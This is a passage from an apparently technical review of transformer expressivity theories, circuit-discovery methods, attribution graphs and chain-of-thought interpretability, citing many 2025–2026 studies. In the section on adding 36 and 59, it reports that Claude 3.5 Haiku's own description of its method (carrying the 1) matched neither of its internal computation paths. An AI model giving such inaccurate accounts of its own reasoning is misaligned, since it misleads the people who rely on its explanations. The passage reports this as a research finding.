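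The theorem doesn't explain why real training succeeds, because the idealised learner has several advantages over gradient descent. It gets the answer to every input of up to n/2 symbols, or about 2 × 10^15 inputs for bit strings of up to 50 bits. It always fits them perfectly, and it comes close to the minimum of a penalty that standard training doesn't include. Huang, Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary initialisation keeps one important part of the penalty small, but they don't prove that gradient descent minimises the whole penalty. The theorem also doesn't estimate how long the training inputs must be before generalisation begins. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension called C*-RASP, with guarantees for growing vocabularies as well as growing lengths. These guarantees also assume an idealised learner that fits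 its data perfectly and favours simple models.

A more useful theorem would assume a random sample of inputs and ordinary gradient descent, and give a length of training input beyond which the model generalises. Without such a theorem, researchers could measure this threshold for C-RASP programs of increasing length. If longer programs consistently needed longer training inputs, the length of the shortest program for a task could be used to estimate the threshold in practice.

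### Two easy tasks that interfere

All of these accounts consider one task at a time, but language models learn many tasks together. Barcelo and colleagues describe two simple tasks that interfere with each other. In the copy task, the model reads a string and writes it again, as in `abcabc`. In the pairs task, every symbol appears twice in a row, as in `aabbcc`. A small transformer learns either task quickly on its own. When trained on a mixture of the two, with a first token indicating the task, it still learned pairs quickly but took about eight times as long to learn copy.

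Lack of capacity can't explain the delay, since the models eventually learned both tasks. They had four layers with four heads each, while two layers are enough even for a combined task with strings such as `aabbcc::aabbcc`, which models also learned slowly. The order of training matters, because training on copy alone before the mixture removed most of the delay. The choice of tasks also matters, since copying and reversing strings interfered with each other much less.

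Once the models had learned pairs, their loss on that task stayed near zero for the rest of training. Barcelo and colleagues suggest that this may have limited the search for a copy mechanism to weights that also solve pairs. They offer two possible causes. A model needs only the current symbol and whether its position is odd or even to predict the second symbol of a pair, so learning pairs first might destroy other information in the positional encodings or teach the model to ignore its attention heads. They did not test either idea or check whether the delay persists when the training settings are tuned separately for each task.

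Resetting parts of the model could distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could train on the mixture until the model has learned pairs, then restore the initial positional encodings in one version of the model and the initial attention weights in another. If only the version with reset encodings then learned to copy strings quickly, the damage would be in the positional encodings; if only the other version did, it would be in the attention heads.

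## Seven theories tested on trained models

Huang, Yang and colleagues tested only C-RASP in their experiments on length generalisation. In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues compared it with six other theories. For each of 19 tasks, they worked out whether the task should be easy or hard for transformers under each theory, writing new proofs where the question was still open. They then tested models on the tasks.

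| Theory | A task is easy if |
|---|---|
| Star-free | Its language is star-free, so masked hard attention can recognise it |
| AC0 | Constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve it |
| TC0 | Such circuits can solve it with threshold gates added |
| C-RASP | A counting program of fixed size can solve it |
| MPC | Many small machines can solve it in a constant number of rounds |
| BAPO | Little information has to pass from earlier tokens to later ones |
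| Sensitivity | Its average sensitivity grows more slowly than the input length n |

AC0 and TC0 are upper bounds, so for them "easy" means only that the theory doesn't rule the task out. Sensitivity applies to only nine of the tasks.

### The information that crosses a cut

Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, introduced the BAPO model that Tomlinson and colleagues later used for lower bounds on chain length. Formally, an (a, b)-BAPO cuts the input into a prefix and a suffix and computes the answer with three functions:

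- f summarises the prefix in a bits, without access to the suffix.
- g has access to the whole suffix and decides, for each prefix token separately, whether to read it. If it selects more than b tokens, only b of them get through, and the answer must be right whichever b they are.
- h computes the answer from the summary, the tokens that got through and the suffix.

All three functions have access to the positions of the tokens, and the answer must be correct for every position of the cut. A task is easy if there are constants a and b that are enough for every n.

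Reading even one token can greatly reduce the number of bits that must be sent. Alice had to send Bob N bits for him to tell whether their strings were equal, but a BAPO needs only one bit and one token. If the cut falls between the two strings, g selects every token in the first string that differs from its counterpart in the second, and any one of them proves that the strings differ. If the cut falls inside the second string, the one-bit summary records whether the prefix already contains a mismatch.

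MAJORITY is hard because no small set of tokens determines the answer. Finding the answer from the suffix requires the number of 1s in the prefix, which takes about log n bits to represent. Schnabel and colleagues prove that reading even n^0.99 tokens would not remove this requirement.

No theorem connects BAPO to transformers, so its support comes from experiments. Schnabel and colleagues found that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini did well on tasks that are easy for a BAPO and failed on fairly small instances of hard ones.

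### Three experiments

Altabaa and colleagues measured accuracy on a scale where 0% is the score of the best constant answer and 100% is perfect. A model solves a task at a given size if it reaches 90%. (For tasks with long answers, they used the plain percentage of answers that were right throughout.)

The first experiment tested small transformers on new inputs of the same length as their training inputs. The models had four layers, a width of 256 and rotary positional encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The researchers trained them on 256 to 65,536 examples, with five random seeds for each setting. They graded a task easy if any run solved it with 256 training examples.

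The second experiment trained models on problem sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. It combined three model sizes with nine ways of encoding position, giving 27 configurations, again with five seeds each. A task counted as easy if any single model solved it at every problem size.

The third experiment used five pretrained models with reasoning switched off: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt contained a description of the task and three solved examples. In this experiment, a task counted as easy if any model solved it at size 128.

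| Task | Theories that predict "hard" | Same length | Longer inputs | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are all bits 1? Is any bit 1? | None | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| MAJORITY | Star-free, AC0, BAPO | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| PARITY | Star-free, AC0, C-RASP, sensitivity | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Look up the symbol at a given position | Star-free, C-RASP | Easy | – | Hard |
| AND or OR of looked-up bits | Star-free, C-RASP | Hard | – | Hard |
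| Parity of looked-up bits | Star-free, C-RASP | Hard | – | Hard |
| AND or OR of a few hidden bits | None | Easy | Easy | – |
| Parity of a few hidden bits | None | Easy | Easy | – |
| Binary addition | Star-free, C-RASP, BAPO | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Nested brackets, one type, limited depth | None | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Nested brackets, one type, any depth | Star-free, AC0, BAPO | Hard | Easy | Hard |
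| Nested brackets, two types, limited depth | None | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Nested brackets, two types, any depth | Star-free, AC0, C-RASP, BAPO | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| One-hop induction | C-RASP | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Two-hop induction | C-RASP | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Three-hop induction | C-RASP | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Does a graph contain a given edge? | Star-free, C-RASP | Hard | Hard | Easy |
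| Is there a directed path? | All except sensitivity | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Is there an undirected path? | All except sensitivity | Hard | Hard | Hard |

A grade of "hard" partly reflects the amount of training. The models in the first experiment trained for only 2,048 steps, and Altabaa and colleagues expect the AND and OR of looked-up bits to become learnable with more data. The results also depend on the positional encoding. On the task with one type of bracket and no depth limit, the models with rotary encodings failed at size 256 even when they trained at that size, but one model without positional encodings solved every size up to 256 after training on at most 32 bracket pairs.

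### The scores, and what a constant guess would score

Counting matches in the table gives the totals that Altabaa and colleagues report. The last row shows the score for predicting "hard" every time.

| Theory | Same length | Longer inputs | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| Star-free | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC0 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
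| BAPO | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC0 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| MPC | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always "hard" | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

C-RASP comes first among the theories that cover every task, but its lead at equal lengths depends on two related tasks. Its score counts two-hop and three-hop induction separately, although both predictions rest on the same argument, which fails for one hop. Without those two tasks, Star-free would lead by 15 to 14. The C-RASP prediction for k hops also relies on a proof that needs at least k + 3 different symbols. The experiments used four, so the proof covers only the one-hop task.

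The lead on longer inputs is more convincing and has independent support. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports results for models trained on strings of up to 200 symbols from regular languages and tested on strings of up to 500. The models stayed accurate on languages in C-RASP, but their accuracy on the others fell steadily as the strings got longer.

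For pretrained models, no theory does as well as always predicting "hard".

Across all seven theories, 34 of 40 "hard" predictions were right at equal lengths, compared with 47 of 83 "easy" ones. Part of this gap arises because 11 of the 19 tasks turned out to be hard, so a random "hard" prediction would be right 58% of the time and a random "easy" one 42%. The theories' "hard" predictions beat chance by 27 percentage points and their "easy" ones by 15. "Hard" predictions are therefore still more informative, as one would expect if training often misses solutions that exist.

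These scores also favour theories that call many tasks hard. C-RASP calls only seven of the 19 easy, the fewest of any theory. (The paper's text says that Star-free is the most restrictive, with eight.)

### MAJORITY and PARITY

Small transformers learned MAJORITY at every size and generalised to 256 bits. This contradicts Star-free, AC0 and BAPO, which all model attention as reading a limited number of positions. About 5% of random 256-bit strings are exact ties, which count here as a majority of 1s. A model that got only the ties wrong would score 89.5% and fail the test. So at this length, the shrinking influence of each symbol does not yet prevent a model from getting most close cases right.

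On PARITY, the models failed even at eight bits with 65,536 training examples. There are 256 strings of eight bits, so each appeared in the training set about 256 times. The models could in principle have memorised the answers, but their accuracy on training examples was only 50% to 59%. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that, of the seven theories, sensitivity comes closest to the real cause. But some of Hahn and Rofin's models did learn PARITY at 25 bits, so the failure at eight bits must also depend on the training procedure.

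The parity of two looked-up bits is a similar case. Star-free and C-RASP correctly predict that it is hard, because neither can express a lookup over a growing range of positions. But the small models learned to look up a single symbol at every size. They could also learn the parity of two hidden bits, though at most one run in 25 succeeded at sizes of 64 and above. They failed to learn the task that combines lookup and parity.

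### One hop, two hops and edges

C-RASP can't express one-hop induction, because a program for it could be used to detect whether a string of a's, b's and e's contains two b's with only e's between them, which C-RASP provably cannot do. To use one-hop induction for this, we write a marker q before every a and b, and double every e so that each symbol takes up two places. For example, `beb` becomes `qbeeqb`. One hop from the second q leads back to the symbol after the first q, which is the most recent letter other than e, so the program can check whether that letter is a b.

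Trained transformers nevertheless learned one-hop induction at every size, and in five of the 27 configurations they generalised to longer inputs. The models that generalised used relative positional encodings, which plain C-RASP doesn't include. Adding C-RASP's positional operations would probably not change the prediction, because even the extended language can't detect the two b's.

The models succeeded at two hops only at size 8, and they never succeeded at three hops. But they had four layers, one more than Sanford and colleagues' construction needs, and the models Sanford and colleagues trained did follow several hops. The failures probably occurred because 2,048 training steps were too few, or because the models needed to train on easier versions first.

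In the edge task, the model receives a list of directed edges and must determine whether a particular edge was in it. This takes a single lookup, but small models failed to learn it when trained only on the final answer. Altabaa and colleagues added a label after every edge marking whether it was the queried edge. With these labels, the models solved every graph size except 128, where the best run reached 87%. One configuration also generalised to graphs with 256 vertices.

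The researchers interpret the original result as a failure of learning, which seems right. But the second version of the task also put the question before the list, so a model could compare each edge with the question immediately and did not have to store the edges for later. A version with the question first and no extra labels would show how much of the improvement came from each change.

### The cost of looking something up by counting

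The main new theorem compares C-RASP with softmax attention on a lookup task. The input lists all L = 2^m possible m-bit keys, each with a value of +1 or −1, and ends with one key as the query. The model must return that key's value. There are 2^L ways to assign the values.

In C-RASP, information about the list can reach the query only through counts. After L items, each count is a whole number from 0 to L, so a program with s counts can end up with at most (L + 1)^s different sets of counts. If two assignments of values led to the same set, the program would give the same answer for both, even for a key on which they differ. It must therefore distinguish all 2^L assignments, which requires

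s ≥ L / log₂(L + 1)

For 10-bit keys this means at least 103 counts, and for 20-bit keys at least 52,429. Letting some counts depend on others doesn't help.

A single softmax head can do the same lookup with vectors of length m + 2. Each key is a vector of +1s and −1s, so its dot product with the query falls by 2 for every bit that differs. The head scales these scores so that each bit that differs divides the weight by 3m. With 20-bit keys, the matching item and the query's own position, which has a value of 0, each get about 42% of the weight. The other million or so keys together get 16%, so the output has the right sign even if they all have the opposite value.

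The theorem is consistent with earlier proofs that C-RASP can simulate softmax transformers with fixed precision. Those simulations use separate counts for every possible query, and the theorem shows that their size must grow exponentially.

Altabaa and colleagues also prove that transformers whose heads always average over all positions need exponential width for this task. They trained such models, along with ordinary softmax models, on keys of two to six bits. The softmax models scored 100% in every run, while the averaging models fell to about 55% at six bits, where guessing gives 50%. The theorem can't explain this failure, because with four layers and 16-bit numbers, its lower bound on the width at six bits is 64 / (4 × 22), which is less than 1. The paper's construction uses 64 counts, which should fit in a model of width 256, so the larger averaging models probably failed because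 training didn't find a solution.

### Why pretrained models failed on different tasks

Small models solved MAJORITY, single lookups, one-hop induction and brackets of limited depth at the lengths they were trained on, but none of the five pretrained models solved these tasks at size 128. The results were reversed on the edge task. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that tokenisation, training data and training on many tasks at once could contribute to the difference.

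The two tests also measured different things. A small model trained on up to 65,536 examples of a single task, while a pretrained model got a description and three examples. To look up position 87 in a list, a pretrained model must also work out which symbol is the 87th, whereas the small models' positional encodings matched the list exactly. Schnabel and colleagues had found that language models could look up a position without trouble, so the format or size of the test may matter. For 128 bracket pairs, the answer had to list every legal next symbol after each of 257 prefixes, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. This partly tests whether a model can write a long answer correctly, and the model makes many forward passes while writing it.

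When Altabaa and colleagues let GPT-5 reason at medium effort, it solved most of the task settings at sizes up to 128. The exceptions were brackets, binary addition and the AND of three looked-up bits. On addition, between 3% and 25% of responses ran out of tokens, depending on the format, but excluding those responses would not have changed any grade. The seven theories describe a single forward pass, so the improvement doesn't count against them.

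The results for models answering without a chain of thought may already be out of date. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on chains of lookups under that condition. The score came from a different kind of test, so it can't replace the grades in the table, but it suggests that failures on lookups in particular may not last.

### What a better theory must model

Altabaa and colleagues conclude that a theory should model attention as both soft and dependent on content, because hard attention can't count and C-RASP can't look things up efficiently. They would also limit the computation at each position, because MPC and BAPO leave it unlimited and so classify tracking five cups as easy.

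But a more realistic model of attention would not necessarily predict the outcomes better. If we added efficient lookups to C-RASP, its predictions for the three lookup tasks, the three induction tasks and the edge task would all change from hard to easy. Two would become right and five would become wrong, so its score at equal lengths would fall from 16 to 13. The new errors would all be on tasks that transformers can express but these models didn't learn, so the theory also has to predict which solutions training finds.

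Some theoretical work has started on this problem. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) takes a C-RASP program and bounds the number of examples a larger transformer needs to learn it. The bound is based on only one way of encoding the program in the transformer's weights, so it could probably be tightened. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* cites a proof that no algorithm can compute, for every C-RASP program, how long the training inputs must be for length generalisation. The paper therefore works with two restricted versions of the language.

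A theory of learning would also have to account for positional encodings, since no single one worked on every task. Relative encodings succeeded on one-hop induction, and sinusoidal encodings succeeded on lookups within the first 20 positions. Only models without positional encodings succeeded on brackets of unlimited depth.

Two-hop induction would be a good first test for such a theory because the models had enough layers and could already make one hop. Researchers could train the same four-layer model for 10 and 100 times as many steps and, in a separate experiment, add the result of the first hop as a training label. A useful theory would predict how many steps each version needs. If the label made the task learnable within the original 2,048 steps, the obstacle would be discovering the first hop when only the result of the second is rewarded. If neither change helped, the theory would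 need to explain why two lookups that a model can learn separately are hard to learn in sequence, even though three layers are enough in principle.

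## Circuits for reasoning within one forward pass

A model that answers a two-hop question correctly may have looked up one fact and used it to look up the next, or it may have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. Test scores can't distinguish the two. Interpretability researchers therefore change the model's activations during a forward pass and measure the effect on the output.

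Researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are its attention heads and feedforward blocks. The residual stream connects every node by an edge to each node in later layers. Counted this way, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has about 32,500 edges. An interpretability circuit is a set of these nodes and edges meant to account for the model's behaviour on one task.

### Patching, ablation and circuit faithfulness

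Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that state, for example, that A is true and B is false, define C as "not A or not B", and ask for the value of C. The answer to this clean prompt is "True". In the corrupted prompt B is also true, so the answer is "False". The researchers store a vector from the clean run, insert it at the same layer and position in the corrupted run, and measure how far the probabilities move back towards "True". A large movement means the vector carries information the answer depends on.

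Ablation removes information by replacing a component's output with zeros, or with its average over other inputs. Researchers then measure how much worse the model does. A large drop in performance shows that the model needs the component, but a small drop is harder to interpret, because some attention heads in GPT-2 do little until other heads are ablated, and then compensate for the loss.

Circuit faithfulness measures how well an interpretability circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, give the example of "The keys on the cabinet", which should continue with "are", and the corrupted prompt "The key on the cabinet". Their score m is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", where a logit is a token's score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. They run the clean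 prompt but give every edge outside the interpretability circuit its value from the corrupted run. For each pair of prompts they compute

(m(patched) − m(corrupted)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupted))

and then average over all pairs. If m is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and 2.4 in the patched run, the result is 6.4/8 = 0.8. A value of 1 means that the chosen edges restore the whole difference. The value can exceed 1 if the other edges normally work against the right answer.

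Patching every edge separately would take tens of thousands of runs, so many methods estimate each edge's effect from gradients and keep the edges with the highest estimates.

### From Dallas through Texas to Austin

A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what it contributes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement for the feedforward blocks of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in 2024. The replacement has 30 million features, few of which are active at any one time, and the researchers label each feature by reading texts that activate it. An attribution graph shows which features influenced each other and the output on a single prompt. The researchers remove the minor features from the graph and group the rest by hand.

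Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also find a direct path from Dallas to Austin that does not go through the Texas features.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, they tested it by intervening in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model produce words that weren't capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

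This swap is good evidence that the model can use a representation of the state to choose the capital. It doesn't show how much the original answer depended on the representation of Texas and how much on the shortcut. Some swaps needed stronger activation, particularly when the replacement wasn't a US state. The effects on other features are weaker evidence than the changed answers. The method fixes activations up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some of these effects agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the model's output.

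### Adding 36 and 59

For 36 + 59, the attribution graph splits into two paths. One path estimates the sum. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for a sum near 92. The other path determines the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The only number that ends in 5 and lies within 5 of 92 is 95, so the two paths together give the exact answer. When the model was asked how it got the result, its answer described carrying the 1, which matches neither path.

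The last-digit feature also works outside sums. It is active on a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal first appeared in 1960, so volume 36 is from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998.

Kisako and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Nikankin and colleagues, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". The addition case partly fits, since the model combines a rough estimate with a memorised table of digit pairs. But together these heuristics can form a reliable method, because the answer is always right if the estimate is within 4 of the true sum. For five-digit numbers the estimate would still have to be that close, so the model would need something more for the middle digits.

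Wrong answers might not reveal the method either. A model whose estimate came out near 86 would answer 85, and so would a person who forgot to carry.

### Stages in propositional logic

Chen, Yan and colleagues looked for a general order of processing in logic problems rather than a list of components. They tested four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 11 logical rules, using 20,000 pairs of prompts in each of two layouts. At every layer, they replaced the vectors for the facts, the logical expression or the query with averages. In Qwen3-8B, this did the most damage in early layers for the facts, middle layers for the expression and late layers for the query. The order was the same in the other models and in prompts that gave the expression before the facts. Patching single positions had the most effect at the tokens that end each part, such as the truth value of a fact.

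The query's late role is unsurprising because the model always answers at the end of the query, so the relevant information has to reach that position. The order in which the facts and the expression play their roles is more informative because it stayed the same when the layout changed.

These results cover only pairs on which a model got both versions right. With the facts first, Qwen3-8B did so on 75.4% of pairs, but Mistral-7B did so on only 35.1%. Random guessing would give 25%, so the Mistral results may include many lucky guesses.

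### Separate circuits for grammar and arithmetic?

Studies of the human brain suggest that language and arithmetic use largely different regions. Kisako and colleagues asked whether they also use largely different circuits in five open-weight language models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For each of ten tasks, they used 500 pairs of prompts to select the 2.5% of edges with the largest estimated effects, then tested those edges on every other task. The table shows circuit faithfulness for four of the tasks in Qwen3-8B.

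| Edges selected for | Tested on calculation | On choosing "is" or "are" | On parsing an expression | On parsing a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 0.60 | −0.01 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Choosing "is" or "are" | 0.24 | 1.13 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Parsing an expression | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Parsing a sentence | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.18 | 0.69 |

Kisako and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of task use largely separate circuits. The edges seem to reflect the calculation rather than the notation, since edges selected on sums written in numerals scored 0.53 on sums written in words, close to the 0.57 scored by edges selected on the word versions.

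The separation is clearer in one direction than in the other. Edges selected for calculation do not help the model choose between "is" and "are", but edges selected for that choice reach 0.24 on calculation, 40% of the 0.60 that the calculation edges reach. Since the calculation edges reach only 0.60 on their own task, much of the model's calculation happens outside them.

Parsing an expression means identifying the part to calculate first, such as 2 * 5 in 6 + 2 * 5. The edges for this task do poorly on calculation, although calculation follows the same precedence rule. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the models don't parse an expression before calculating, and may handle several terms at once by memorisation or heuristics.

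### A shared format for intermediate results

Larger models seem to work through some expressions in order. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) * 2 + 7. Over successive layers, the most prominent number was first the intermediate value 21, then 42, then the answer, 49. The step from 21 to 42 took about 8% of the model's depth. Repeating the measurement on many expressions could help to estimate how much depth a reasoning step usually takes, since one example doesn't give a general rate.

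To read these values, the researchers use a technique they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the vector at one position would change the last-layer vectors at that position and later ones. Averaging this over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J. They multiply an intermediate vector h by J and then convert the result into token probabilities as the model does after its last layer:

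lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation and W is the matrix that produces the logits. The most probable tokens are words that the vector tends to make the model write, now or later. Because J is an average over many contexts, the lens can assign high probability to a word that the model never writes in the current context.

The lens shows "spider" on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each word has its own direction in the space of vectors. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the vector and left the rest unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-hop questions, such swaps produced the intended new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

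Swapping the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer directly. This suggests that the model derives the answer from the intermediate result, and that the swap doesn't work merely because the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8".

Gurnee and colleagues then built a representation of each intermediate result without using the lens. They split it into a part made of a few word directions, which accounted for 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions, and swapping the remainder did so on 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the word directions at their original values, the rate fell from 28% to 6%. So most of the remainder's effect also passed through the word directions.

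Other tasks don't depend on these word directions. After the researchers swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" in the vectors for a question about a Spanish passage, the model named a French author when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Removing the ten most active word directions at each position, across many layers, reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to near zero but hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge tests.

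Gurnee and colleagues compare this shared format to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory in which many brain processes can read a small store of information. Anthropic also published invited responses by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, find many parallels but note that the model largely lacks the self-sustaining activity of the brain's workspace. Another respondent, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, replicated the core claims on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. He accepts that models store some intermediate results in this way but isn't convinced of all the finer details.

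The lens captures only part of this store because it covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. Swapping number words often failed, possibly because the model keeps small numbers elsewhere or because the lens has the wrong directions for them. The workspace shows where some intermediate results are but not which components produce them, so it is not a circuit in the interpretability sense.

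### Two circuits with almost nothing in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) challenge the assumption that a task has only one circuit. Their main example is indirect object identification. After "Ana and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Ana" to "Ben". They searched GPT-2 for a set of edges that produces this preference when every other edge is set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first set.

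The two sets, A and B, contain 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each gives the right answer on every test example. They share 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either, while random sets of these sizes would share about 46. As more such sets were found, up to 20, the group of edges common to all of them shrank steadily. One set had only three edges, and none was indispensable, because a search that excluded any one of them still found good alternatives.

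Removing either A or B from the full model lowered accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing, so both also pass the usual test of necessity. This is surprising because removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, and B alone does the task perfectly. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to B, or B works only when the model's other edges are switched off. In the second case, B would show a way GPT-2 can do the task, but not how it normally does it.

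Chen, Jin and colleagues favour a different explanation, that a model normally performs a task through many overlapping mechanisms. They argue that the search methods are still useful, because each set of edges is causally relevant and is one of many valid ways to perform the task. That is a fair defence of the methods, but accepting it means no longer claiming that a search has found the only mechanism.

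A higher faithfulness score doesn't show that one candidate circuit is better than another. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) constructs pairs of equally sized circuits in which the higher-scoring one reproduces the intact model's behaviour less well. The score is measured with unusual values everywhere outside the circuit, so a circuit can score well for reasons that don't apply when the model runs normally.

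### Paraphrases, error nodes and fixed attention

An interpretability circuit found on one prompt template may not carry over to another. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that a common gradient-based method selects markedly different edges when researchers paraphrase the prompts. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven of the analyst's choices and finds that the resulting circuits can't substitute for one another.

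Circuits may seem to differ because researchers compare them in too much detail. Two sets of edges might carry out the same algorithm with different components, and *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) notes earlier evidence that coarser structure stays consistent across training and model size. The stages that Chen, Yan and colleagues found in four models fit this view. But a coarse enough description will fit almost anything, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the same circuit has different interpretations at different levels of abstraction. This explanation therefore works only if researchers choose the level of abstraction before they compare circuits.

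Attribution graphs also have gaps. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes show only a small fraction of the mechanism. Wherever the replacement model differs from the original, they add an error node, which nobody can interpret. They also copy the attention weights from the original run, so a graph can't show why a head attends to one position and not another, which is most of the mechanism in an induction head. Each graph covers one output token, while a written chain of thought can spread a mechanism over many.

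"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" treats an attribution graph as only a hypothesis, which interventions in the original model can confirm. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, replacing its Texas features with California features changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. This confirms part of the graph but can't show what the graph is missing.

### Telling the mechanism from a summary

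*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a tiny model to show which tests can help distinguish between candidate circuits. The model's input X is 0 or 1, two nodes A and B both copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Keeping only A and setting B to 0 gives the right output for both inputs, and so does keeping only B and setting A to 0. Both circuits are perfectly faithful and as small as possible, so neither faithfulness nor size distinguishes them.

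Intervening on single nodes does distinguish the explanations that keep only A or only B from the full model. If X = 1 and we set A to 0, the full model still outputs 1 because of B, but the explanation that keeps only A gives 0. If X = 0 and we set A to 1, the full model outputs 1, but the explanation that keeps only B gives 0. Only the explanation with both nodes is right every time.

Researchers could run the same kind of test on GPT-2. They would choose edges that belong to A or B but not both, write down what each candidate predicts, and then patch these edges one at a time and in combination while the rest of the model runs normally. Combinations matter because a second path can hide the effect of losing the first. The test should include paraphrased prompts and prompts that the model gets wrong. If one candidate predicted the results clearly better than its rivals of the same size,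 researchers could reasonably call it the mechanism. If A and B together predicted better than either alone, each would summarize one part of a redundant mechanism. If all the candidates translated into the same short program, researchers would know the algorithm but not which components carry it out.

A similar test could separate the two paths from Dallas to Austin. Researchers would change the city in the prompt to Oakland but hold the state features at their values for Texas. The path through the state would then favour "Austin" and the shortcut would favour "Sacramento", so the difference between the two logits would show which path is stronger. Repeating this with a few hundred cities and several wordings of the question would show how often the model takes the two steps.

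## What happens inside a model while it writes a chain of thought

An attribution graph explains a single output token, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and each one becomes input for those that follow. The chains of thought (CoT) that Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Even a separate graph for every token would not show how one sentence led to another.

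Another difficulty is that the model draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Patching activations within a run can show how the model chose the tokens in that run, but not how the text would have continued after a different choice.

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, try to apply activation patching to a whole chain of thought. They record each attention head's output at every token while a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, reasons through a simple maths problem. They then insert these outputs at the point where the same model answers without reasoning. No single head made a meaningful difference. Inserting the outputs of a selected set of heads together moved the model's output towards what it produces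 after reasoning. Outputs recorded on a different problem had a similar but weaker effect, so part of the effect can't come from the solution to the problem at hand. The method is also slow, taking about 30 seconds per token on one graphics processor, so a chain of 4,208 tokens would take 35 hours even with this small model.

An example from Bogdan and colleagues shows what an explanation could aim at instead. The question is how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit stands for four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the leading 6 needs only three (110), so the answer is 19. The model first heads towards 20. In sentence 13 it starts converting the number to decimal, which gives 419,430, a number with 19 binary digits. It then writes that this conflicts with 20, rechecks its arithmetic and finds the mistake.

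- At the level of components, the question is which heads and feedforward blocks made the model write a particular digit of 419,430.
- At the level of sentences, it is why the chain ended at 19, and most of the answer is sentence 13.
- At the level of strategy, it is how the whole chain is organised. Here the model gets the answer in two ways and resolves the disagreement.

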